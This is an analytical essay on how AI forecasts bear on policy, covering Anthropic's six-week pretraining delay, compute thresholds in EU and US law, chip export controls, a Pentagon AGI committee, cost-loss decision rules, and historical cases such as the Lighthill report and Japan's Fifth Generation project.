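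The estimate comes from the project's three-stage model of AI progress, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The first stage, like the original AI 2027 model, extends METR's time horizons to predict when AI will automate all of a company's coding. The second estimates how long AI will then need to match the research taste of the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research, and the model calculates how quickly the systems improve themselves.

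All three stages use the same equation for progress. Software efficiency, *S*, grows at a rate of *R* / *S*^β, where *R* is research effort and β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the researchers' taste. Better AI increases *R*, which creates the same kind of feedback loop as in Davidson's model.

A delay to pretraining barely affects *R*, because researchers continue their experiments with the models they already have. They lose only the extra help that the new model would have given them. If that model would have made research 6% faster, they would lose about two and a half days of progress over a 42-day delay. They can then use everything they learned during the delay in the training run.

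Developers can also improve existing models through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. If those models are not good enough and the danger depends on the delayed model, the postponement could be close to the full six weeks. A median doesn't reflect that possibility well. With a 10% chance of a 42-day postponement and a 90% chance of two and a half days, the median is two and a half days but the average is more than six days.

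The estimate also depends on parameters that the project describes as intuitive guesses. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a related model in which changing one assumption, how quickly AI learns to judge which results have real value, moved the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything from June 2027 to February 2029. An error like this may affect the estimate of the delay less, since it shifts the arrival date both with and without the delay. A mistake about how much each new model speeds up research would matter more. Lifland and colleagues had just found that AI was contributing much more to research than their model had predicted. If their model still understates that contribution, losing a better AI model for six weeks delays progress by more than two or three days.

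Other models make progress depend more on computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a four-month doubling time would become eight months. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about research is contestable, and that this assumption rules out AI improving its own software explosively without more compute. A government choosing between limits on compute and limits on research would need to know which model is more accurate.

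### Comparing the delay with other measures

The AI Futures model is probably more useful for comparing measures than for predicting the exact effect of one. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated the effects of both. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a stricter measure that would let companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable.

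| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
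| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | about a year |

The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to one AI model after another, whereas Anthropic has delayed a single training run. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both come from the same forecasting model. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he calls generous.

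### Effects outside the model

The model leaves out some technical factors, including shortages of training data and the automation of chip design and manufacturing. It also can't predict how people would respond to the delay. Rivals might use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival would have reached dangerous capabilities first, the delay might not postpone them at all.

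Other responses could increase the benefit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* suggests that a pause by one company could alarm governments into acting. Both effects are plausible, but a six-week delay to one training run is a much weaker signal than the pause that essay describes.

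Progress may also catch up afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold: the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it, and companies can then get back to where they would have been. Anthropic plans to start the run in January with six more weeks of research to draw on, so both conditions could easily hold.

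The largest omission is the purpose of the delay. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If they make the next model harder to steal or less likely to act against its users, the risk could fall even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. Estimating that benefit would require another causal forecast, of how much extra time and safety work reduce the chance of harm. People disagree about this even more than about the length of the delay. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement.

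## Where forecasts enter laws and government plans

Governments have used AI forecasts for years when they set compute thresholds, restrict chip exports and plan for the next decade. The estimates of what Anthropic's delay would achieve are only days old and have had little time to affect policy.

It is easier to show that officials cited a forecast than that it changed their decision. A forecast changed a decision only if it reached officials before they decided and they would have chosen differently without it. The blog post *Powerful Predictions* describes a search that found only three official documents citing Epoch AI: a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a page of questions and answers on the EU's AI Act, and the Dutch government's vision for generative AI. The search was brief and AI-assisted, so it probably missed some.

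EU negotiators agreed on the EU's compute threshold in December 2023, but the European Commission cites a 2024 estimate of the cost of training a large model. The citation is therefore no evidence for the blogger's suggestion that Epoch AI's research may have informed the threshold. Epoch AI worked with the Commission's research centre during 2023, which is a more plausible route, although it doesn't show that the advice affected the threshold.

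### Compute thresholds in current laws

As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" under the AI Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the law presumes that a model meets this standard if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

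California and New York use a threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the operations used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. All developers of such models have some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures.

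The revenue test also depends on a forecast that the most dangerous models will come from companies with large sales. That has mostly been true so far, but a start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. Such a company would be exempt from the heavier duties no matter how much compute it used.

The laws also differ in how easily officials can change the threshold. In the EU, *Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend it "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission can do without a new law. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold, though from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year.

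### The forecast inside a fixed number

A fixed compute threshold implies a forecast even if the people who wrote it never made one. Suppose the largest training run is at the threshold when legislators choose it. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest run will reach ten times the threshold in about 18 months. At Epoch AI's latest estimate of 5-fold growth a year, it will take about 17 months.

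The EU's negotiators could have predicted roughly how fast training compute would grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the threshold. Grok-3, which xAI released 23 months later, used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 22-fold increase, or 5-fold a year. In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers had published a trend in which compute doubled every six months. Extending it from GPT-4 would have given about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025, which is low but close enough for a legislator's purposes.

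The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, 20 months after negotiators agreed on the compute threshold. At 5-fold annual growth, the largest training run would have grown about 15-fold in that time. The largest known run is now about 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American ones. The Commission wanted to capture models at least as good as the most advanced so far, but a fixed threshold can do that only while the most advanced models are trained with close to that amount of compute.

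The cost of reaching the threshold, which the Commission's page puts at tens of millions of euros, also falls as chips improve. If a run at the threshold cost €30 million in 2024 and computing power per euro kept growing by 50% a year, the same run would cost about €4 million in 2029, which many more companies and some universities could afford.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

When the EU's law entered into force in 2024, it applied to very few models. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one model available in the EU had officially crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by July 2024, and outside estimates put several others above it. A year later, Epoch AI listed 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that might be.

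Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will be trained with more compute than thresholds such as 10²⁶ FLOP, which California and New York later adopted. The researchers first projected the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and run length. They then assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, adjusting for the number of developers competing near the frontier. Finally, they drew random samples from that distribution and counted the models above each threshold.

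They repeated the calculation for three scenarios. The second column below is the cost of the hardware for the largest training run in 2030.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The direction of the forecast is much more certain than the size of the increase. Even in the conservative scenario, in which investment stalls after disappointing progress, the number of models rises about sixfold in three years. But if every model took the same work, a regulator would need nearly nine times as many staff in the aggressive scenario as in the conservative one. The researchers had already lowered their spending assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios because their first versions implied an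 unreasonable demand for electricity by 2030.

The count also depends on what a regulator treats as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one, because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that treated every such version separately would cover many more models. The projection includes only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or set a record. The full number of models far below the frontier could easily be four times higher than projected.

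Outsiders often can't tell whether a particular model is over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. When a developer doesn't disclose enough, Epoch AI may infer training compute from benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute. Epoch labels its estimates for ten of the 33 models speculative. It lists Inflection-2.5 at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, although the model's developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would put it slightly below. Regulators can ask developers for the real figures, so this uncertainty is a bigger problem for forecasters.

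### Why one threshold can be both too low and too high

The growing number of models above the thresholds is a reason for governments to raise them, since otherwise they would regulate hundreds of models that are far behind the best. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

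This table starts with the largest training run at the EU threshold. It assumes that the largest run grows 5-fold a year and that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, the slowest of those estimates.

| Years later | Largest training run (FLOP) | Compute needed to match the original model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
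| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²³ |

After three years, a threshold that tracks the frontier should be more than 100 times higher, while one that tracks a particular dangerous capability should be 27 times lower. If a government wants to examine new capabilities, its threshold should rise. If it fears that someone will use a model to make a weapon, the threshold should fall until society has defences, because the danger is the same whether or not better models exist.

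The fastest estimate can't describe a lasting trend. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, it would drop from 10²⁵ to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in three years, far less than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Nobody has trained anything close to GPT-4 with that little. But even at the slowest estimated rate, such thresholds will eventually become unworkable, because people could train dangerous models on small clusters that no regulator monitors.

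The developer of ESM3, a biology model, trained it with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should give it that designation anyway, which the law allows if a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and ESM3 exceeded it. Setting a lower threshold for one dangerous subject relies less on a forecast of general AI progress.

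Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more compute on each task, for example to reason for longer or to try many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. None of the rules Ansari surveyed, including the AI Act, imposes duties based on how much compute a model uses when it runs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including this compute in any measure of what a model can do.

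Lawmakers would find that hard to apply, because before releasing a model a developer knows how much compute it used for training but not how much customers will spend on each task. Heavy use is expensive and often requires a cloud provider, so governments could monitor it in other ways, such as by requiring providers to verify their customers' identities.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection is strong against a law that treats compute as a measure of danger, but weaker against one that uses compute only to choose which models to examine more closely, the role Ansari would keep for it. The AI Act combines these approaches, because crossing its threshold already triggers the full set of duties, but the Commission can also designate models below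 it.

### The forecasts behind chip export controls

American export controls also rest on forecasts, though officials have rarely expressed them as numbers. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them.

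The policy can work only if computing power matters greatly to military and economic strength, China cannot make enough advanced chips itself for many years, and the controls slow China down more than they encourage its chip industry. The last condition is a causal forecast, and nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls.

Chinese developers did more with limited hardware than many officials expected. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1, which it released in January 2025, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 export rules, and the United States banned its sale to China in 2023. In a letter his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), Senator Jim Banks wrote that DeepSeek had caught much of the national security community by surprise.

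That surprise doesn't show that the controls failed. DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The officials seem to have been more wrong about how good a model developers could make with a given number of chips than about whether the shortage would hurt them.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave Congress an estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. People who favour strict controls can cite that figure as evidence that China still depends on foreign chips. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls, which reduce his company's sales, give Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to grow. Both sides could accept Kessler's estimate, because their disagreement is about how the controls will affect Chinese output years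 later.

American restrictions on China have since both tightened and loosened. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a December 2025 law that gives the Treasury clear authority over investment in Chinese technology. The Treasury's existing rules ban some investments in AI systems trained above set amounts of compute and require investors to report others. Also in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. There is no public sign that a better forecast of Chinese chip production led to either decision.

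### A Pentagon committee with orders to study forecasts

Congress has ordered the Defense Department to take AI forecasts into account. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force.

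The committee must analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to AGI, from AI agents to brain-inspired computing, over several time horizons. It must also assess where America's adversaries are heading and write a policy for adopting AI systems more advanced than any that exist. It must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified version for the public. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

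The law doesn't require the committee to make its own forecasts, or to record probabilities that someone could score later. It also doesn't define AGI, though Kraus notes that an earlier version defined it as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The committee will have to choose a definition before it can tell a general much about when to expect AGI.

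Banks asked more specific questions in his letter, including how well the United States can predict the capabilities of Chinese models before their release, and how large the Defense Department thinks the gap is in performance and in total training compute. He also asked whether AI could speed up AI research so much that one country would gain a lasting lead. The committee could test its own ability to predict Chinese models' capabilities by writing down the benchmark scores it expects before each major release.

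It is unclear whether the committee has ever met. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that it had met or even existed, though the law doesn't require the department to announce either. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer and by law a member of the committee, described the department's AI strategy at length in his written testimony to Congress in May (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026) but didn't mention the committee. The omission is weak evidence, since the hearing covered many other subjects.

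Even a committee that started on time could have met only three or four times before its deadline. Congress gave it no staff or budget, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that its senior members may leave the work to subordinates who write a report that does no more than meet the legal requirements. Congress also asked for only one report. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times within a year, so the committee's analysis may be out of date well before the committee dissolves.

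In October 2026 President Trump announced a separate White House body, the "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it. The intelligence agencies would be a natural source for the estimates of Chinese progress that Banks wants, but the director of national intelligence isn't on the Pentagon committee's list of members.

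### Official scenarios

Several governments have preferred scenarios to probabilities. In 2023 Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. It built them by varying a few major uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario, many people misuse widely available AI tools and the authorities struggle to keep up. In another, AI disappoints investors and progress slows.

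An official can use such a set of scenarios to check whether a plan would still work in very different futures. But the British scenarios have no probabilities, so they don't help a minister decide how much to spend on preparing for each one, and nobody can score their accuracy. The scenario in which AI disappoints looks least like 2026, but including it was not a mistake, because it was never presented as likely.

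The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has similarly set out scenarios for AI through 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, continues or speeds up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of many governments, draws on those scenarios and on work by the Forecasting Research Institute. It concludes that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate. This is a fair summary of what experts disagree about, but it leaves readers to judge how likely each outcome is.

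Such reports may influence governments mainly by persuading them that the future of AI is worth studying. The OECD's *AI's potential futures*, a summary of an earlier report, urges governments to invest more in foresight. It mentions forecasts of economic gains ranging from a 1–7% rise in world GDP by 2033 to a tenfold increase over several decades if someone builds AGI. Yet most of its ten recommendations, such as clear liability rules and more safety research, would make sense at either end of that range. If a government adopts them, an outsider can't tell whether any forecast influenced the decision.

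### Predictions that companies and writers put before officials

AI companies also take their forecasts directly to governments. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. The company used the date to argue for tighter chip controls, government testing of models and better security at AI laboratories.

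Four months later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which included stronger enforcement of chip controls and government evaluation of advanced models. Anthropic may have influenced these measures, but officials had received more than 10,000 public comments, many asking for similar measures, and the plan didn't adopt Anthropic's date. Stronger evidence of influence would be an internal memo showing that officials chose a deadline or a budget because they expected powerful AI by 2027.

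The forecast now looks better than many people thought at the time. Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which most prize-winning mathematicians could not do. But Hong's tests at Epoch AI suggest that the best models are still worse than a good employee at ordinary research work, so the claim about most disciplines has yet to come true.

The AI 2027 scenario also reached senior officials. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. The interview is good evidence that he read the forecast and thought about it. But AI 2027 was written to warn readers about a race with China, and Vance saw the race as a reason not to stop, which is probably not the lesson its authors hoped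 he would draw.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance...*, reports on a survey released in September 2026 in which dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked in the Defense Department. Officials who believe this may pay more attention to forecasts of dangerous AI, but they could have formed the belief from news reports, their own use of AI or their colleagues rather than from forecasts.

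### Why officials often ignore forecasts

American intelligence agencies have made little use of the accurate forecasts available to them. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny 2022) describes the four-year tournament that produced the term "superforecaster." A team of trained forecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, although researchers can't fully check that figure because some of the data are classified. A later study found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts from this tournament and a similar project.

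*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* is by a former British Treasury adviser who led a team there on the economic response to the war in Ukraine and now runs the Swift Centre, which provides forecasting to organisations. He says senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so a precise answer to somebody else's question is of little use to them. A minister's staff may also send back a briefing as too technical if it contains a bare percentage. When he asked dozens of officials about the long reports funders had paid for, most laughed and said they had no time to read them.

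He is one practitioner, and his centre competes for the same funding as the platforms he criticises. But other evidence supports him. The British government and the American intelligence agencies have both closed their internal forecasting markets, and Sempere and Karger made the same complaint about questions nobody in government had asked.

Ignoring a forecast can also be reasonable. Few forecasts cover the effects of officials' own actions, and a small gain in accuracy wouldn't change most decisions. The former Treasury adviser thinks numbers are most useful when they show that two people in the same meeting have estimates 40 percentage points apart. On that view, a ministry can benefit from forecasting even if its forecasts are no better than anyone else's.

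Spokojny compares several ways to bring forecasts into government. The easiest is to publish them and hope officials read them, which is how most AI forecasts reach governments now. He doubts this works, because officials can pick the forecasts that suit them. An early-warning team inside a ministry would be closer to decision-makers but might still be easy to ignore. He sees more promise in asking forecasters how likely each proposed policy is to succeed. However, he expects officials to resist the interference and admits that researchers haven't rigorously tested the approach.

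The most ambitious approach would break a policy into the steps it needs to succeed and forecast each one. Spokojny gives the example of sending weapons to Ukraine, where forecasters would estimate how many weapons the United States can deliver, how many units will learn to use them, and how likely Russia is to withdraw as a result. He considers this unworkable across a whole government because it would take too many people and too much reorganisation.

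Forecasting the effects of a single policy as important as chip export controls looks more feasible. Forecasters could estimate how many advanced chips Chinese companies will obtain in 2028 with and without the controls, how many of those Huawei will make, and how much the difference will affect the models Chinese companies can train. Some of those numbers would be known within a few years. Kessler and Huang might well give similar estimates of Huawei's output for next year but very different ones for 2030, in which case Congress would know which part of their argument to investigate.

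## What it costs to act on a wrong forecast

The harm from a wrong forecast depends on what people do because of it, so an error of a few percentage points can do more harm than a much larger one. Kessler's estimate of Huawei's chip output, for example, could be badly wrong and harm no one if Congress would have kept the same export controls anyway.

### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple way to work out when an error matters. Suppose a bad event would cost *L*, and a precaution that costs *C* would prevent the whole loss. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the precaution pays when

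*p* > *C*/*L*

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of the event exceeds 10%, so someone who waits until the event is more likely than not will wait far too long.

A hypothetical ministry can spend £1 million to protect hospitals against a cyberattack that would otherwise cost £20 million. On average, the protection saves money if the probability of an attack is above the cut-off of 1/20, or 5%. The table shows three possible errors, with amounts in millions of pounds.

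| Forecast | True probability | Ministry's choice | Expected cost | Expected cost of the best choice | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | No protection | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 20% | 2% | Protection | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 20% | Protection | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts in the top two rows are both off by 18 percentage points, but underestimating the risk costs five times as much as overestimating it. The 40% forecast is off by more than either and has the worst expected Brier score relative to an accurate forecast. It costs nothing, though, because the ministry would have protected the hospitals anyway.

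An error costs money only if the forecast and the true probability are on opposite sides of the cut-off. In this example, an overestimate can waste at most £1 million, while an underestimate can cost up to £19 million. The imbalance reverses when protection is expensive. If protection cost £15 million, the cut-off would be 75%, an overestimate could waste up to £15 million, and an underestimate could cost at most £5 million. Erring on the side of caution therefore makes sense for a low-cost measure such as a hospital drill, but it can be a mistake for an expensive one such as banning a widely used technology.

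The ministry can't know the true probability in advance, but it can still apply the rule by averaging the plausible estimates, weighted by how likely each seems to be right. If it thinks 2% and 20% are equally likely to be right, it should use 11% and buy the protection.

Palmer and Richardson also explain that the Brier score measures the average value of forecasts to users whose ratios of cost to loss are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a result the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1966. The score can therefore be a poor guide to how useful a forecast is to an emergency planner whose cut-off is around 1%.

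### What the rule leaves out

Few precautions prevent the whole loss. If the £1 million precaution prevents only half of it, the ministry saves £10 million instead of £20 million when an attack comes, and the cut-off doubles to 10%. In general, the cut-off is *C*/(*eL*), where *e* is the share of the loss that the precaution prevents. For most proposed AI rules, estimating *e* requires a causal forecast that is often very uncertain.

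The rule also treats the decision as a single choice between acting now and never acting. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10%, no attack can come for a year, and by then the ministry will know whether one is coming. Protecting the hospitals now costs £1 million. Waiting costs an average of £100,000, because the ministry will have to pay only one time in ten. Waiting is better even though 10% is above the cut-off. But if the protection takes two years to install, waiting a year could leave the hospitals exposed. Because a government may learn more by waiting, steps that nobody can reverse, such as releasing an open model that thousands of people download, deserve more caution than steps like a reporting rule, which a government can repeal.

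People may also disagree about the size of the loss. If one adviser puts it at £20 million and another at £2 billion, the cut-off is either 5% or 0.05%, and a better estimate of the probability won't settle their disagreement. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes the extreme case, in which some people count every life that could ever exist as part of the loss from human extinction. That makes the loss so large that almost any probability would justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. They are right that a calculation with an unlimited loss is useless for setting a budget. The problem is less serious for disasters whose damage has a plausible upper limit, such as an attack on a power grid.

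Costs and losses often fall on different people. Suppose an AI company would pay the whole £1 million for a safeguard but would bear only £4 million of the £20 million loss. Its cut-off is 25%, so when the risk is between 5% and 25%, the company will decline a safeguard that is worthwhile for society. A regulator may err in the other direction and demand safeguards that aren't worth their price, because voters will blame it for a disaster but it doesn't pay the compliance costs.

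Finally, the rule minimises the average loss, but a government may care more about avoiding a ruinous one. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, modelled a hazard with a 1-in-30 chance of occurring on any day in a 30-day month, where protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average monthly loss is lowest when the warning system raises false alarms on 8% of safe days, but limiting the losses in very bad months means tolerating false alarms on 23% of safe days. Under his assumptions about the system's accuracy, this change would raise the share of hazards it catches from about 47% to 75%.

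Stephenson also found, in the sceptics' favour, that as events get rarer, a warning system reduces the average loss only if it issues far fewer warnings than there are events. Otherwise, false alarms cause more loss than the system prevents. His model assumes that there are many independent events and that forecasts get less informative as events get more extreme. Both results are about repeated hazards, so they apply much better to AI-enabled fraud than to a single catastrophe.

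### Britain acts on a pessimistic view

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research funding. The two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. The council's chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for an independent opinion. Lighthill worked on it for 39 days, according to the historian Jon Agar.

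The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them, which he called building robots. He thought the first two had produced respectable if disappointing results, but he considered the bridge, which included general problem solving, a failure. His main reason was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of ways to combine the elements of a program's knowledge grows far faster than the knowledge itself and soon exceeds what any computer can search.

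Lighthill's forecast for the next 25 years was quite accurate. Respected scientists had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He thought a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever", and no such program existed by 2000. He expected progress to come from specialised systems built with detailed knowledge of one subject. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, fits that description. He was too pessimistic about machines reading handwriting, which he said appeared "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

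The bigger mistake was to stop the forecast at 2000. Lighthill considered anything later too uncertain to mention or to use in research decisions, which in effect valued any later benefits at zero. But basic research can take 50 years to produce benefits, and an uncertain benefit still has value. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit of £1 billion in 2022 was worth about £230 million in 1972, so even a 5% chance of it would have justified spending more than £11 million.

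Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the Lighthill report. The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. In 1982 two Cambridge academics, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, reviewed the field and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had basically agreed with Lighthill in one of the replies published in 1973.

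It is less clear that Lighthill's forecast caused the cuts. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) shows that the research council steered the supposedly independent report from the start, and argues that Lighthill's criticism came from his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Edinburgh's department also had bitter internal disputes over administration and access to computers. The council may have wanted a reason to do what it already intended. Lighthill himself later claimed that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh.

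Nobody can say how much Britain lost from the cuts. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued in his reply that the work Lighthill called a bridge was the field's basic research, and that it was hard to see how the other two parts could thrive without it. If he was right, the cuts also damaged the work Lighthill wanted to keep. But some researchers stayed productive. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had sided with Lighthill, left Edinburgh for Sussex in 1974 and worked on computer vision, and Bushell credits him with laying the groundwork for much of today's image recognition.

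### Japan acts on an optimistic view

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer Project to produce a new kind of computer that would draw conclusions from stored knowledge, using logic programming and many processors working in parallel. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* records that the researchers built five models of "parallel inference machine", one with 512 processors. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) gives the total investment as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

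The machines worked, but hardly anyone bought the technology. A 1992 *New York Times* article, summarised by the economist Thayer Watkins, called the project Japan's "lost generation". Ordinary processors improved so fast that specialised machines lost their advantage, and AI later advanced mainly through neural networks, which learn from data rather than following rules that people write. The ministry was right that computers would one day handle knowledge and language, but it was decades too early and chose the wrong design.

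The project's defenders reject that verdict. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue that the project was always meant to do basic research for the benefit of the world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive, and that it succeeded. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considered the plan the most valuable part, because Japan's leading experts had gathered the best information from around the world, agreed on a view of the future and shared it with industry. The project also trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands.

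These are real benefits, but a government could have trained engineers without committing to one kind of machine. Agreement among experts is also less useful if they agree on the wrong design. The claim about the project's purpose has some support, since the official policy behind it included making an international contribution, but a project is much easier to call a success once its defenders stop judging it by commercial results.

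Japan's optimism also led other governments to fund AI research. The American government saw the Japanese project as a challenge to its lead in technology and launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, more than twice as much as Japan spent. Britain had cut AI research after a pessimistic report, but it responded to Japan with the Alvey Programme, which funded the research again from 1984.

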